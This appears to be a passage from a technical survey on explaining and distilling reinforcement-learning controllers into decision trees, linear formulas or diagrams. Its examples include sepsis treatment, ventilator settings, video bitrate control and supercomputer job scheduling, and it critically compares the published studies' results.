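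Raghu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network on the MIMIC-III records. Like the clinicians, it rarely chose vasopressors for patients with SOFA scores up to 15. For the sickest patients, with scores above 15, its choices differed from the clinicians'. Raghu and colleagues think this is because the records included so few of these patients, and they advise against relying on the network for this group.

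Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician in 2018. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes its design, which uses 48 variables, four-hour windows and 25 pairs of doses, and aims to maximise survival at 90 days. The AI Clinician has no neural network. It sorts patients' states into groups of similar states and estimates from the records how patients move between groups under each pair of doses. It then uses policy iteration, which calculates the value of every group under the current policy, switches each group to its best action, and repeats until nothing changes. (Wang and colleagues describe this last step as Q-learning.)

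The result is a table with one pair of doses for each group. A doctor could look up the doses but not easily question them, because a patient belongs to the group whose average is closest across all the variables. No short statement such as "lactate above 4" explains why two patients get different doses, so a policy can be hard to understand even without a neural network.

### Distilling a sepsis policy from recorded states

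There seems to be no published decision tree distilled from a sepsis-dosing policy. The first steps toward one would be easy, because the data contain up to 18 windows for each of 17,898 patients. A researcher could query the 2017 network in as many as 320,000 recorded states, fit a tree with CART, and measure how often the tree and the network agree on held-out patients.

The rest of the DAgger loop requires the tree to treat patients. A simulator could replace them, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu and Komorowski, 2018) uses the kind of reinforcement learning that builds a model of how patients' states change. But a tree trained on such a model would also learn from the model's errors.

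High agreement with clinicians would be easy to reach and would be little evidence of a good policy. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. A tree with a single leaf, "no vasopressor", would therefore match about 85% of their vasopressor decisions but never give the drug to a patient who needed it.

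VIPER's weighting is meant to prevent this by making CART give more weight to states where a wrong action would do a lot of harm. The 2017 network estimates Q, so a researcher could calculate the weights. But each state's weight depends on the worst of the 25 pairs of doses, which may well be one that clinicians almost never gave to such a patient. The network's estimate for that pair would then be based on very little data, so CART could end up giving the most weight to states where the network's estimates are least reliable.

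### A ventilator tree that a clinician could dispute

The closest published example is for mechanical ventilators. *Methodology for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) calls its printed tree a distilled policy, but its trees are labelled CQI, which suggests that the researchers learned them directly. CQI usually stands for *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019), a method that learns a tree by reinforcement learning and adds a split only if it would raise the policy's estimated future reward by enough.

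The printed tree first sorts patients by PaCO₂, the pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood, which is normally about 35 to 45 mmHg. One path goes like this:

| Test on the path | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is PaCO₂ below 19.5 mmHg? | No |
| Is PaCO₂ 92.1 mmHg or higher? | No |
| Is the average pressure in the airways low? | Yes |
| Leaf: give much smaller breaths | |

The researchers acknowledge that clinicians aim for very different ranges of PaCO₂. These two thresholds separate only extreme cases, so patients at 30 and 85 mmHg follow the same branch. The first is breathing out too much carbon dioxide and the second far too little. Smaller breaths remove less carbon dioxide unless the ventilator also delivers them faster, so this branch could make the second patient worse.

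The researchers suggest that the small breaths protect the lungs from overstretching. A clinician could reply that overstretching is more of a worry when airway pressure is high. The tree doesn't settle the question, but it gives the clinician a specific rule to dispute. The tree may split where it does because patients at the extremes have such different outcomes that separating them raises the estimated reward most.

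The shallowest of these trees also performed poorly. Its score for the change in patients' blood oxygen was negative, and the researchers say it did badly on complex cases.

### A tree of what clinicians usually do

Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, start from the clinicians instead of a learned policy. They fit a tree to the treatments in the records, which makes the clinicians' behaviour policy readable, and then turn it into a recommendation:

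1. Fit a tree that predicts the clinicians' treatment from the patient's state. Each leaf holds a group of similar patients and the share who received each treatment.
2. In each leaf, keep only the k most common treatments.
3. If k is 1, always recommend the most common treatment. If k is larger, offer the remaining treatments in proportion to how often clinicians chose them, or pick the one with the best average outcome in that leaf.

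They tested this on sepsis and on rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic joint disease for which patients see a doctor every few months. Most arthritis patients stay on their current drug, so an ordinary tree split on the previous drug and grew large because it then repeated many of the same tests in each branch.

Matsson and colleagues therefore used one tree to predict whether a patient switches drugs and another to predict the new drug. Suppose a patient takes a conventional drug and the first tree gives a 20% chance of switching. The second tree gives 50% for a TNF inhibitor (a newer drug that blocks an inflammatory protein) combined with a conventional drug, 30% for a TNF inhibitor alone, and 20% for the current drug. Dropping the current drug and rescaling the other two gives 62.5% and 37.5%. Multiplying these by the 20% chance of switching gives 12.5% and 7.5%, and the chance of staying on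 the current drug is 80%. With k at 1, the policy keeps the patient on the current drug. With k at 2, it gives the current drug an 86% probability and the combination 14%.

A third tree handles the first treatment, which is easier to predict than later ones. The researchers limited each tree to a depth of nine tests and required every leaf to hold at least 1% of the data, so no tree can have more than 100 leaves. The paper includes the arthritis trees but not the sepsis trees. For patients who switch, the printed tree recommends the combination if they are taking a conventional drug or a TNF inhibitor alone, and a TNF inhibitor alone if they are taking neither.

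Matsson and colleagues scored how well the trees predicted clinicians' choices, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For arthritis, the three trees together scored 94.9, a single tree 92.0, and a recurrent neural network that used the whole patient history 91.8. For sepsis, the three trees scored 86.8, the single tree 86.9 and the network 88.1. Splitting the decision didn't help for sepsis, perhaps because clinicians adjust fluids and vasopressors continually, rather than occasionally deciding whether to switch treatments as they do for arthritis.

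### What the records suggest about these trees

The arthritis data covered 1,565 patients and eight treatment options. The reward was 10 minus the patient's next disease activity score, where a score above 10 means at least moderate disease. The sepsis data covered 11,482 patients from MIMIC-III and 25 pairs of doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death.

The next table shows averages over 50 random splits of the data, with the sepsis rewards converted to survival rates. These are off-policy estimates, and the last column gives the number of patients whose records effectively determine each sepsis estimate.

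| Policy | Arthritis reward | Estimated sepsis survival | Effective number of sepsis patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' actual choices | −1.1 | 85.8% | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 87.1% | 64 |
| Three most common, in proportion | −0.5 | 87.6% | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 92.7% | 7 |
| Q-learning on grouped states | 0.0 | 93.0% | 14 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.0 | 94.7% | 2 |
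| Random treatment | 1.7 | 99.0% | 2 |

For arthritis, always choosing the most common treatment would lower the disease score by an estimated 1.8 points at each stage of treatment. The estimate has an effective sample size of 406 patients, and the clinicians' result falls well outside its range over the 50 splits.

The sepsis gain is much less certain. In the middle half of the splits, estimated survival with the most common treatment ranged from 83% to 91%, which includes the survival rate under current practice. The higher estimates further down the table are based on a handful of patients, and the 99% survival estimated for random doses is not credible. The evidence for the policy with three options is stronger, but that policy leaves the final choice to the clinician.

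Following the clinicians' most common choice can work better than their own decisions if doctors make different mistakes and the majority is usually right. An and colleagues gave the same explanation for their heating tree, which copied the most frequent answer of a search that varied from run to run. That search varied only by chance, but a doctor who departs from the usual dose may have seen something that the records leave out.

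### Trees that remember the patient's history

A clinician's next decision often depends on what happened earlier, but an ordinary tree uses only the inputs it is given. Matsson and colleagues therefore include the previous treatment among the inputs. In *POETREE*, Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022) instead built a tree that changes from one decision to the next.

They train it by gradient descent with softened tests, as with the differentiable trees for batteries and heat pumps. Each leaf gives a probability for every action, a prediction of the patient's next measurements, and a short list of numbers that summarises the history. At the next decision, those numbers shift the tree's thresholds. In a tree for antibiotics, for example, the temperature threshold depends on whether the patient has already shown signs of infection.

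The antibiotic data came from 4,222 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, with eight measurements at each of up to six steps. On a scale where 50 is chance, the tree scored 68 for predicting prescriptions, a recurrent network scored 67, and a tree without history scored 50. Converting the softened tests into ordinary thresholds cut accuracy from 79.9% to about 76%. The resulting tree is also harder to follow than it looks. The numbers that carry the history are unlabelled, so a reader can see that a threshold has moved but not always why.

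POETREE is meant to describe how doctors practice, so it can also help find exceptions. In 8.4% of all visits in data from an Alzheimer's disease study, the tree predicted with at least 90% confidence that the doctor would order a brain scan, but the doctor did not. A hospital could review such cases without using the tree to make any decisions.

### Whose mistakes the tree copies

Matsson and colleagues argue that researchers should build readable policies from the start instead of explaining a neural network afterwards. Their example is the 2017 network, which recommended lower vasopressor doses for severely ill patients than clinicians gave, for reasons that were hard to make out. A tree distilled accurately from that network would recommend the same low doses. A doctor could find the leaf responsible, but couldn't tell from the tree whether lower doses were better for these patients or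 the training data had included too few of them.

A tree fitted to clinicians' choices has the same problem. Suppose that in one leaf 40% of clinicians start a vasopressor and 60% wait. With k at 1, the policy always waits, even if the 40% are right. Learned policies often disagree with clinicians about this decision. Wang and colleagues' policy would have given a vasopressor to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours after onset, whereas clinicians gave one to 10.7%. The policies in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* also left patients untreated less often than clinicians, who did so about a quarter of the time. Such policies may be wrong, but a tree that copies the majority could never recommend a vasopressor where most clinicians wait.

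Patient records provide less evidence about a policy the further it departs from current practice, and researchers have tried policies that depart only to a limited extent. Raghu and Komorowski blended a learned sepsis policy with the clinicians' own and estimated that the mixture improved on current treatment. Matsson and colleagues raised the probability of switching arthritis drugs above that of clinicians. At most of the settings they tested, this lowered the estimated disease score but made the estimates much less certain. A policy that picks whichever of the three most common treatments has the best outcome departs further from practice, and its estimate for sepsis rests on an effective sample size of seven patients.

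### Learning rules from a trial

Records from a randomised trial are a better basis for learning from outcomes, because chance decided who got which treatment. *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search* (Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel, 2022) used data on 1,056 patients from an HIV trial comparing zidovudine alone with a combination of two drugs. Its method uses neither a teacher network nor a tree.

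The method produces a few rules, each giving a range for one or more of the patient's characteristics, such as "aged 20 to 60 and under 80 kg". A patient who fits any of the rules gets the first treatment, and everyone else gets the other. Each rule marks out a box in the space of possible patients. The leaves of a tree are also boxes, but they have to fit together without overlapping, while these boxes can lie anywhere. The number of possible boxes roughly doubles with each patient in the data, so the search starts with a few and adds another only if it would improve the estimated outcome.

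In simulations, policies made of up to ten boxes did about as well as a neural network and clearly better than trees. But the test was hard for trees because the best treatment depended on whether the number of negative values among four variables was odd or even, so splitting on any one variable alone gained nothing.

The method also covers only one decision per patient. A sepsis policy has to choose a dose every few hours, and each dose affects the patient's state at the next decision.

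### An explanation written by a language model

In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) keep a neural network and have a language model write the explanation. Using records from MIMIC-III and eICU, they trained a policy that chooses among four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Two other models, one made of boosted trees, can override it. To write the explanation, the language model receives the patient's state, the chosen action and relevant medical text.

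The language model writes its explanation after the other models have chosen the dose, so its reasons may not be the ones that determined the choice. A tree that chooses the dose doesn't have this problem, because the path to the leaf is the calculation. A doctor may still find a written paragraph easier to read than a tree.

A clinician can most easily challenge this system's few explicit rules. If the two extra models are confident about both fluids and vasopressors, the rule for combining them picks only the treatment with the higher probability, even if the network recommended both. Another rule sorts newly admitted patients into risk groups and counts any group with a death rate of up to 40% as low risk, with no intervention needed. Kumar and colleagues report that 10% to 30% of sepsis patients typically die in hospital, so a group could do worse than average and still be labelled low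 risk.

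## The case for hand-written rules and for other explanations

Copying a neural network into a tree makes sense only if the network beats rules engineers can write by hand. Even then, a tree may not be the best way to explain or check the network.

### A trial with 63,508 viewers

Puffer is a free website, run from Stanford University, that streams six American television channels live. *Learning in situ* describes a randomised trial on the site. The server picked a bitrate controller at random for each session, and viewers didn't know which one they had. Between January 2019 and February 2020, Puffer streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 registered users.

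The main comparison covered about eight months of 2019. Picture quality here is a standard score for how closely the compressed picture matches the original.

| Controller | How it picks a bitrate | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBA | Rule based on the buffer | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| MPC | Planning, with a simple speed forecast | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| RobustMPC | Planning, with a cautious forecast | 0.12% | 16.01 |
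| Pensieve | Neural network | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| Fugu | Planning, with a neural forecast | 0.13% | 16.64 |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than BBA, but the difference is within the margin of error, and its picture quality was worse. Neither MPC nor RobustMPC beat BBA on both stalling and picture quality. Only Fugu did, and the Puffer researchers had designed it. Its neural network only predicts how long a chunk will take to download, and an ordinary planning program then chooses the bitrate. They trained the network on Puffer's records. When they trained the same design in an emulator, it did far worse on the live site than any other controller.

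They also retrained Pensieve on connection speeds recorded on Puffer. In a further month of testing, the new version did better than the old one but was still significantly worse than BBA and Fugu.

*Learning in situ* reports that a similar network raised bitrate by 1.6% in a Facebook trial of 30 million streams. Facebook's researchers could not detect any change in stalling beyond statistical noise.

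The Puffer comparison was somewhat unfair to Pensieve because the other four controllers received the picture-quality score of every available version of a chunk, while Pensieve had only the bitrates. But BBA also delivered a higher average bitrate than Pensieve, even though Pensieve was trained to maximise bitrate. Puffer's live streams also limit the buffer to 15 seconds, and its researchers accept that Pensieve could still be useful for pre-recorded video on familiar networks.

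The Puffer study also shows that small field tests can mislead. Only 4% of its streams stalled at all, so a few bad connections can decide a comparison. The researchers calculate that it takes about two years of viewing to distinguish two controllers whose true performance differs by 15%. PiTree's tests on real networks totaled little more than 50 hours. The data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so confirming a 3% loss would take 25 times as much, or about 50 years of viewing, which is more than Puffer streamed in the whole study. A loss as small as the one PiTree's designers report can realistically be measured only in simulation, where the tree and its teacher face identical conditions.

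### Copying a better teacher

The tree builders can accept these results and copy a different controller, as PiTree already did with RobustMPC, which has no neural network. None of the bitrate trees described earlier copies Fugu, the obvious next teacher. Copying it would be awkward because it uses measurements from the server's networking software that a player on a phone usually can't access. Speed is also a weak reason to replace Fugu's neural network, which takes less than 0.3 milliseconds per chunk on the server.

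They can also point to ComTree's results, in which both distilled trees scored far higher than BBA in a simulator that replayed Puffer recordings. This is encouraging, but the Puffer researchers found that controllers ranked differently in their emulator than on the live site. The trees would need a live trial to establish whether they outperform BBA in practice.

The case for hand-written rules is weaker where a learned controller has beaten them on real equipment, as RL-CC's boosted trees beat DCQCN on most measures. It is stronger in heating, where the best TreeC tree did little more than a thermostat.

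### Explaining a choice by its consequences

Even if a neural network performs well enough to keep, a list of thresholds may not help an operator much in understanding why the network chose a low bitrate. The thresholds apply to past measurements and don't show the benefit expected from that choice.

In *CrystalBox*, Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2023) compare two moments in a video. The recent chunk sizes and download times are similar and the buffer is steady, yet the controller picks a medium bitrate at the first moment and a high one at the second. When they used LIME to explain both choices, it listed the same inputs as most important for both bitrates at both moments, so an operator would not learn why the choices differed.

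CrystalBox uses the fact that the reward in video streaming is a sum. The action value Q can therefore be split in the same way:

Q(s, a) = future quality − future changes of bitrate − future stalls.

With invented numbers, the explanation would look like this:

| Moment and bitrate | Quality | Changes | Stalls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, medium (chosen) | 12 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| First, high | 17 | −2 | −7 | 8 |
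| Second, medium | 12 | −1 | 0 | 11 |
| Second, high (chosen) | 17 | −2 | 0 | 15 |

The operator can see at once that the risk of stalling made the difference.

Nobody can calculate these sums during operation, because they depend on future network speeds. Patel and colleagues instead replay recorded speeds in a simulator, let the controller run, and add up each kind of point earned after each decision. Some runs begin with a choice the controller would not have made, so the data also cover the alternatives. A second neural network then learns to predict the sums. The controller doesn't change, so it loses no performance.

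The worked example compares CrystalBox with LIME, not with a tree. Patel and colleagues expect other explanations based on input features to fail in the same way, but this isn't obvious for trees. If a tree gives two states different bitrates, some test must separate them, such as "did the last chunk take longer than three seconds?" That test identifies a relevant difference between the states, which LIME's lists did not. The tree still doesn't show how the other bitrate would have performed, but an engineer could add this by printing the average predicted quality, changes and stalls in each leaf.

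CrystalBox predicts the total future rewards of a choice, but a network like Pensieve outputs probabilities and never calculates those totals. If the prediction favours a bitrate that the network did not choose, either the network or the predictor could be wrong. The method also depends on informative rewards at every step, so it would be harder to apply to a treatment policy whose main reward, the patient's survival, comes at the end.

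### Explaining a choice in an operator's terms

In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) object more directly to trees. They used Trustee to extract a tree from Gelato, a neural bitrate controller, and used it to explain why Gelato had picked a low bitrate while the buffer was recovering. The full tree had 195 tests and the pruned one had 61. Even in the pruned tree, the path for this decision had seven tests, on the buffer, the sizes of past chunks and the quality of upcoming ones. Agua's explanation for the same decision was "extreme network degradation".

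It arrives at such answers in five steps:

1. A language model reads a survey of the field and proposes concepts, which an operator can edit. The list for video has 16, including "volatile network throughput" and "nearly full buffer".
2. A language model describes each recorded state in words.
3. Another model scores how similar each description is to each concept.
4. A small model learns to predict these scores from the controller's internal numbers.
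5. A linear formula learns to predict the controller's output from the scores.

The explanation comes from the last step. In an invented example, if the concept "extreme network degradation" has a score of 2 and a weight of 1.5 for the lowest bitrate, it adds 3 points to that bitrate's total. The operator sees the concepts that added the most points.

Patel and colleagues report that Agua matches its controllers 93% to 99% of the time across video streaming, congestion control and the detection of attacks that flood a server with requests. They also report that it beats Trustee by up to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. At least one of the Trustee trees must have scored about 0.3 or less, although Trustee's developers report 0.99 for Pensieve. The controllers differ, and the measures may too, so this result doesn't show that trees generally copy controllers this badly.

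Agua also has an advantage in this comparison because its surrogate starts from the controller's internal numbers, whereas a tree works from the raw measurements. A close match shows that the formula reproduces the controller's output, but not that the label "extreme network degradation" accurately describes what the controller detected. The label's accuracy depends on the language model's descriptions and on the similarity scores.

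Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst add in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions* that Agua assumes its concepts cover everything that influences the controller's decisions, but gives operators no way to verify whether they do. An explanation can therefore sound plausible and still be incomplete.

A tree builder could reply that "volatile throughput" is easy to measure, for example as the gap between the fastest and slowest of the last eight downloads. A tree can test that gap directly, much as Sharan and colleagues' congestion-control trees test the slope of recent delays. The operator then gets a familiar idea with an exact threshold, and no language model has to interpret the state. This only works for concepts that can be written as a formula, and "anticipation of network congestion", another of Agua's concepts, would be much harder to define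 that way.

### One formula for each region

Another option is to replace the network with several simple formulas, each covering one region of states. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025), in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, argue that a single readable model may copy a controller well on average but struggle where the controller's behaviour changes quickly. They also want an explanation that suits everyone who works with a controller, from the engineer who tests it to the technician who adjusts it.

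Their method chooses a set of reference states and assigns every other state to the region of the nearest one. It starts with a single region and a single linear formula. When the formula's error along a recorded run grows too large, the state at that point becomes a new reference state with its own formula. If two neighbouring regions end up with nearly the same formula, the method merges them.

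They tested it on two small tasks with two inputs each. The first was to reach a corner of a square without falling into a pit. The best distilled policy had 13 regions. All the distilled policies together averaged a return of 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the neural teacher. More than a tenth of the runs were outliers that averaged about −8, often because the policy failed to steer around the pit. In the second task, a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The best distilled policy had 32 regions, and all the distilled policies together averaged 93.53, compared with 93.48 for the teacher. But the teacher never scored below 93.3, while the worst run of a distilled policy scored 71.

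One of the car's formulas is

force = −0.375 × position + 3.004 × velocity − 1.205.

Deproost and colleagues interpret the weights as the importance of each input, but judging importance also requires each input's range. Although velocity would matter eight times as much as position by weight alone, the car's velocity never exceeds 0.07, so the velocity term changes the force by at most 0.21 in either direction. Most of the force comes from the constant.

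The regions are harder to read than the formulas, because a person would have to compare the state's distances to all 32 reference states to find out which formula applies. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest dividing the states along single inputs in a future version, as trees do. They also warn that "nearest" becomes less meaningful as the number of inputs grows. There is still a good case for putting formulas in the leaves of a tree, which also reduces chattering in industrial controllers.

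### Checking the network directly

Engineers can check every path of a decision tree before it controls a building's heating. This advantage is less clear now that researchers can prove some properties of neural controllers without distilling them into trees.

Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved two properties of Aurora, the neural congestion controller. Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions stay excellent, and eventually lowers the rate if they stay poor. Their program searches for a sequence of k decisions, starting from any state, in which the required change doesn't occur. If there is none, the property holds for runs of any length, because every k consecutive decisions must include the change. The first proof needed two decisions and took a few seconds. The second needed five and took about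 four and a half hours, because the program has to analyze a linked copy of the neural network for each decision.

*Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, from June 2026, checks whole ranges of states for two kinds of property. Monotonicity means that the controller responds in the expected direction, so a faster connection should not cause a much lower bitrate. Robustness means that a tiny change in the measurements should not cause a large change in the action. The check works like this:

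1. Take two copies of the network, and let the second copy's inputs differ from the first's only by a small permitted amount.
2. List every pair of actions that would break the property.
3. For each pair, have a solver search the whole range for a state in which the two copies choose those actions.

If the solver finds such a state, the property is false, and the engineer has an example of the failure. If it rules out every pair, the property holds throughout the range. The researchers recorded a result as unknown if the solver did not finish within ten minutes.

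They applied this to Pensieve, to a version of Aurora with nine inputs, and to CMARS, which divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users. For Pensieve, they counted only drops of three or more bitrate levels as failures. Pensieve could therefore pass even if it cut the bitrate from 4.3 to 1.85 Mbps because the connection had become slightly faster.

When each of Pensieve's inputs was limited to the middle 60% or 80% of its range, the solvers settled most questions, usually by proving that the network had the property being tested. A few failures remained even at the end of training. Over the full ranges, the solvers timed out on many more questions. For Aurora, the solvers proved all three properties over the middle 70% of each range, but one solver found failures of all three over the full ranges. The most striking failure was in CMARS, where a change of at most 0.001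 in inputs that run from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29 in a lightly loaded network.

The percentages overstate the coverage. If all 25 of Pensieve's inputs vary, the middle 80% of every range contains only 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4%, of the possible combinations. The excluded edges also matter most, because they include a nearly empty buffer, where a bad bitrate is most likely to freeze the video.

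Smaller networks are easier to check. Cutting Pensieve from 103,174 parameters to 27,142 left its training reward almost unchanged and reduced the number of unknown results by about 45%. An engineer who needs guarantees could therefore try a smaller network before trying a decision tree.

A single tree is still far easier to check. Each leaf covers an interval of every input, so an engineer can test two leaves at a time to see whether a small permitted change could move a state from one to the other. A tree with 200 leaves has 40,000 ordered pairs, so with 25 inputs the test takes at most a million interval comparisons. A computer can finish these in well under a second, and they cover the full range of every input. The method doesn't extend easily to boosted trees, because their leaves combine in too many ways.

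However, a proof about a tree applies only to that tree. Metis's tree agrees with Pensieve on about 84% of choices, so checking the tree proves nothing about what Pensieve does in the other 16%, or in states that nobody recorded. If the network stays in control, engineers should check the network. Neither kind of check shows that a controller performs well, since one that always picks the same bitrate would pass every test described here.

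### Devices that can't run the network

CrystalBox and Agua add models to a network that already needs a lot of computation, and proving a property of the network doesn't make it faster. Even the smaller version of Pensieve needs roughly 27,000 multiplications per decision, whereas a balanced tree with 200 leaves needs about eight comparisons. Rounding the weights to whole numbers helps on some hardware, but it didn't make RL-CC's network fast enough for NVIDIA's network card.

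On such a device, a hand-written rule can need as few computing resources as a distilled tree, so the tree is worth using only if it performs better than the best hand-written rule under real conditions.

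## Whether a tree can be small enough to read and good enough to run

Deployers often want a single tree that can run on a device too small for the neural network and that engineers can read. Critics reply that a tree large enough to perform well is too large to read. RL-CC reports that a single tree small enough for the network card performed badly. Agua counts 61 tests in a bitrate tree that had already been pruned.

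### How far a bitrate tree can shrink

When Metis distilled Pensieve into a decision tree, CART had nothing left to split at about 1,000 leaves. Meng and colleagues pruned the tree to 200 leaves and lost less than 0.6% of the quality of experience (QoE).

They also refitted their trees for Pensieve and AuTO with different numbers of leaves. Agreement with the networks varied by less than 10% over the range, which they give as 10 to 5,000 leaves in one place and 20 to 5,000 in another. The upper end can apply only to AuTO, unless they collected more training data for Pensieve.

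A tree with 20 leaves fits on one page, but the test measured agreement with Pensieve, not QoE. The 200-leaf tree makes the same choice as Pensieve about 84% of the time. A tree that did 10% worse would match it about 76% of the time, and so differ on about one chunk in four instead of one in six. The effect on viewers would depend on which chunks those were, and Meng and colleagues don't report QoE for the smaller trees. ComTree later matched Pensieve's QoE on two sets of recordings with about 20 leaves, which partly fills this gap. The 200 leaves in Metis and the 100 in PiTree were therefore probably more than the task required.

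AuTO's flow scheduling may need larger trees than Pensieve. Even with 20 leaves, the Pensieve tree copied its network better than the best LIME and LEMNA formulas did, but Meng and colleagues claim this advantage for the AuTO trees only at 200 leaves or more.

The paper prints four layers of the 200-leaf tree, which contain at most 7.5% of its tests. Four layers of a 2,000-leaf tree would contain less than 1%. From the printed layers, a reader can see which measurements the tree tests first, but usually can't work out which bitrate it would choose.

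### A job scheduler for supercomputers

Deployers also claim that a tree can be small enough to read and good enough to schedule jobs on a supercomputer. The scheduler decides which waiting job to start next. Users state how many nodes (separate computers within the machine) a job needs and how long they expect it to run. Many supercomputers start jobs in order of arrival, but let a short job go ahead if it won't delay the one at the front.

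In *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling*, Li, Lan and Papka (2024) trained a deep Q-network (DQN) for scheduling and distilled it into a decision tree. They describe the tree as easy to understand, quick to make decisions and better than simple rules.

The network scores one job at a time. Its inputs are the number of nodes requested, the expected running time and how busy the machine is. The scheduler scores up to 20 jobs at the front of the queue and starts the one with the highest estimated Q. At each step, the reward is

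−(sum of 1 / running time, over all jobs waiting or running).

A one-hour job therefore costs ten times as much per step as a ten-hour job, which encourages the network to clear short jobs first.

Li and colleagues ran the DAgger loop for five rounds on 10,000 recorded jobs, fitting the tree to the network's Q values. To keep the tree small, they trained it only on states with more than three jobs waiting. When the queue is shorter, the choice matters less because a job that isn't chosen will probably start soon anyway.

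They tested the tree on 2,500 further jobs from each of two machines at the San Diego Supercomputer Center. They measured waiting time and slowdown, which is the sum of a job's waiting and running times divided by its running time.

| | SP2 (128 nodes) | DataStar (1,664 nodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time and slowdown, compared with order of arrival | up to 70% lower | up to 36% lower |
| The same, compared with the DQN | up to 3% higher | up to 5% higher |
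| Reduction in tree size from leaving out short queues | up to 34% | up to 48% |
| Performance lost by leaving them out | up to 1% | up to 2% |

Li and colleagues compare trees 10 and 12 tests deep with the DQN. They also ran trees eight tests deep but leave them out of those comparisons, so performance may already be falling at that size.

The tree took 0.3 milliseconds to select a job, compared with 20 for the network. But the network has only about 800 parameters, and scoring 20 jobs takes roughly 15,000 multiplications, so most of the 20 milliseconds was probably software overhead. A 20-millisecond delay would also hardly matter for jobs that run for hours.

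The case for this tree therefore depends on whether people can read it. A tree ten tests deep can have 1,024 leaves, and the paper prints only the top two levels. Each leaf contains a Q value instead of an action. To explain why the scheduler started one job, a person might have to follow 20 paths and compare the Q values.

Even so, the top two levels of the tree were useful. Li and colleagues had also trained a network with a reward that included the time jobs had already waited, which seemed to fit their goal of reducing slowdown. The tree copied from that network mainly tested waiting time, and further analysis showed that it behaved much like a rule that runs jobs in order of arrival. The tree trained with the other reward mainly tested running time and preferred short jobs. Average waiting time and slowdown were up to 66% lower with this reward than with the one that included waiting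 time. An engineer can therefore spot a badly chosen reward without reading most of the tree. But the study doesn't test a handwritten rule that starts the shortest job first, which might do nearly as well if the tree mostly favours short jobs.

### Merging repeated parts

A tree can be large because it contains the same tests more than once. If a heating policy applies the same ten tests on three branches, a tree needs 30 tests, because only one branch can lead to each node. A decision diagram can store the ten tests once and connect all three branches to them.

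Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, convert trees into diagrams of this kind:

1. Put all the tests in one fixed order and merge identical parts.
2. Swap neighbouring tests in the order wherever this makes the diagram smaller.
3. Remove impossible branches, such as one for a room that is above 22 °C but not above 20 °C.
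4. Merge further parts that differ only in states the original controller doesn't cover.

The first step may add many tests because it imposes a single order on them, whereas each branch of a tree can begin with whichever test is most useful there. The next table gives the number of tests for four of the 25 controllers.

| Controller | Tree | Diagram after step 1 | Final diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
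| 10rooms | 8,648 | 1,332 | 344 |
| traffic_30m | 6,286 | 11,088 | 2,350 |
| exploding-blocksworld.5 | 2,490 | 14,857 | 3,635 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 85,685 | 1,304,402 | 72,192 |

The final diagrams were 16% smaller than the trees on average. Eight of the 25 were smaller, eight were the same size and nine were larger. Allowing oblique tests led to less sharing and larger diagrams in early experiments.

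Merging saves memory, but it didn't make any of the large controllers readable. The two smallest diagrams, with 12 and 13 tests, came from trees that were already that size. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that shared parts are easier to understand, just as programmers prefer code without duplication. This is plausible, but they don't test it on readers. Sharing also removes some information, because several routes may lead to the same node, and a reader who reaches it can't always tell from its position which test results led there, as they could in a tree.

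### Accepting a small, known loss

A tree can also be large because it records decisions that hardly matter. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that leaves out such decisions while keeping the loss of performance within a chosen limit, ε. If the goal is to maximise the chance of success and ε is 0.01, the tree's chance of success is at most one percentage point below the best possible.

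The tool requires a complete model of the system, including the probability of every outcome of every action. A program called a model checker uses this model to calculate the best policy and its exact performance. The tool discards states where the choice of action makes little or no difference, fits a tree to the rest and has the model checker calculate the tree's performance. If the loss exceeds ε, the tool simplifies less aggressively and tries again. For trees with fewer than 50 nodes, it also tries replacing each test that leads to two leaves with a single leaf. It keeps the replacement that reduces performance least and repeats this until any further replacement would push the loss above ε. Ringer and Tokic's pruning is similar but estimates the loss from trial runs.

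In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of making it slide south. An earlier version of the tool needed 33 nodes, counting both tests and leaves. The new version needs 21 with no loss and five with ε at 0.001. Under the five-node policy, the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

For two stations sharing a network link, the tree shrank from 125 nodes to five when ε was 0.000001, and to three when ε was 0.01. The largest reduction was from 171,373 nodes to one, for a protocol that lets processes take turns using a shared resource. Almost all of the original tree recorded choices that made no difference to the result. The controller appears to be the same as pnueli-zuck.5, for which merging cut the number of tests by only 16%.

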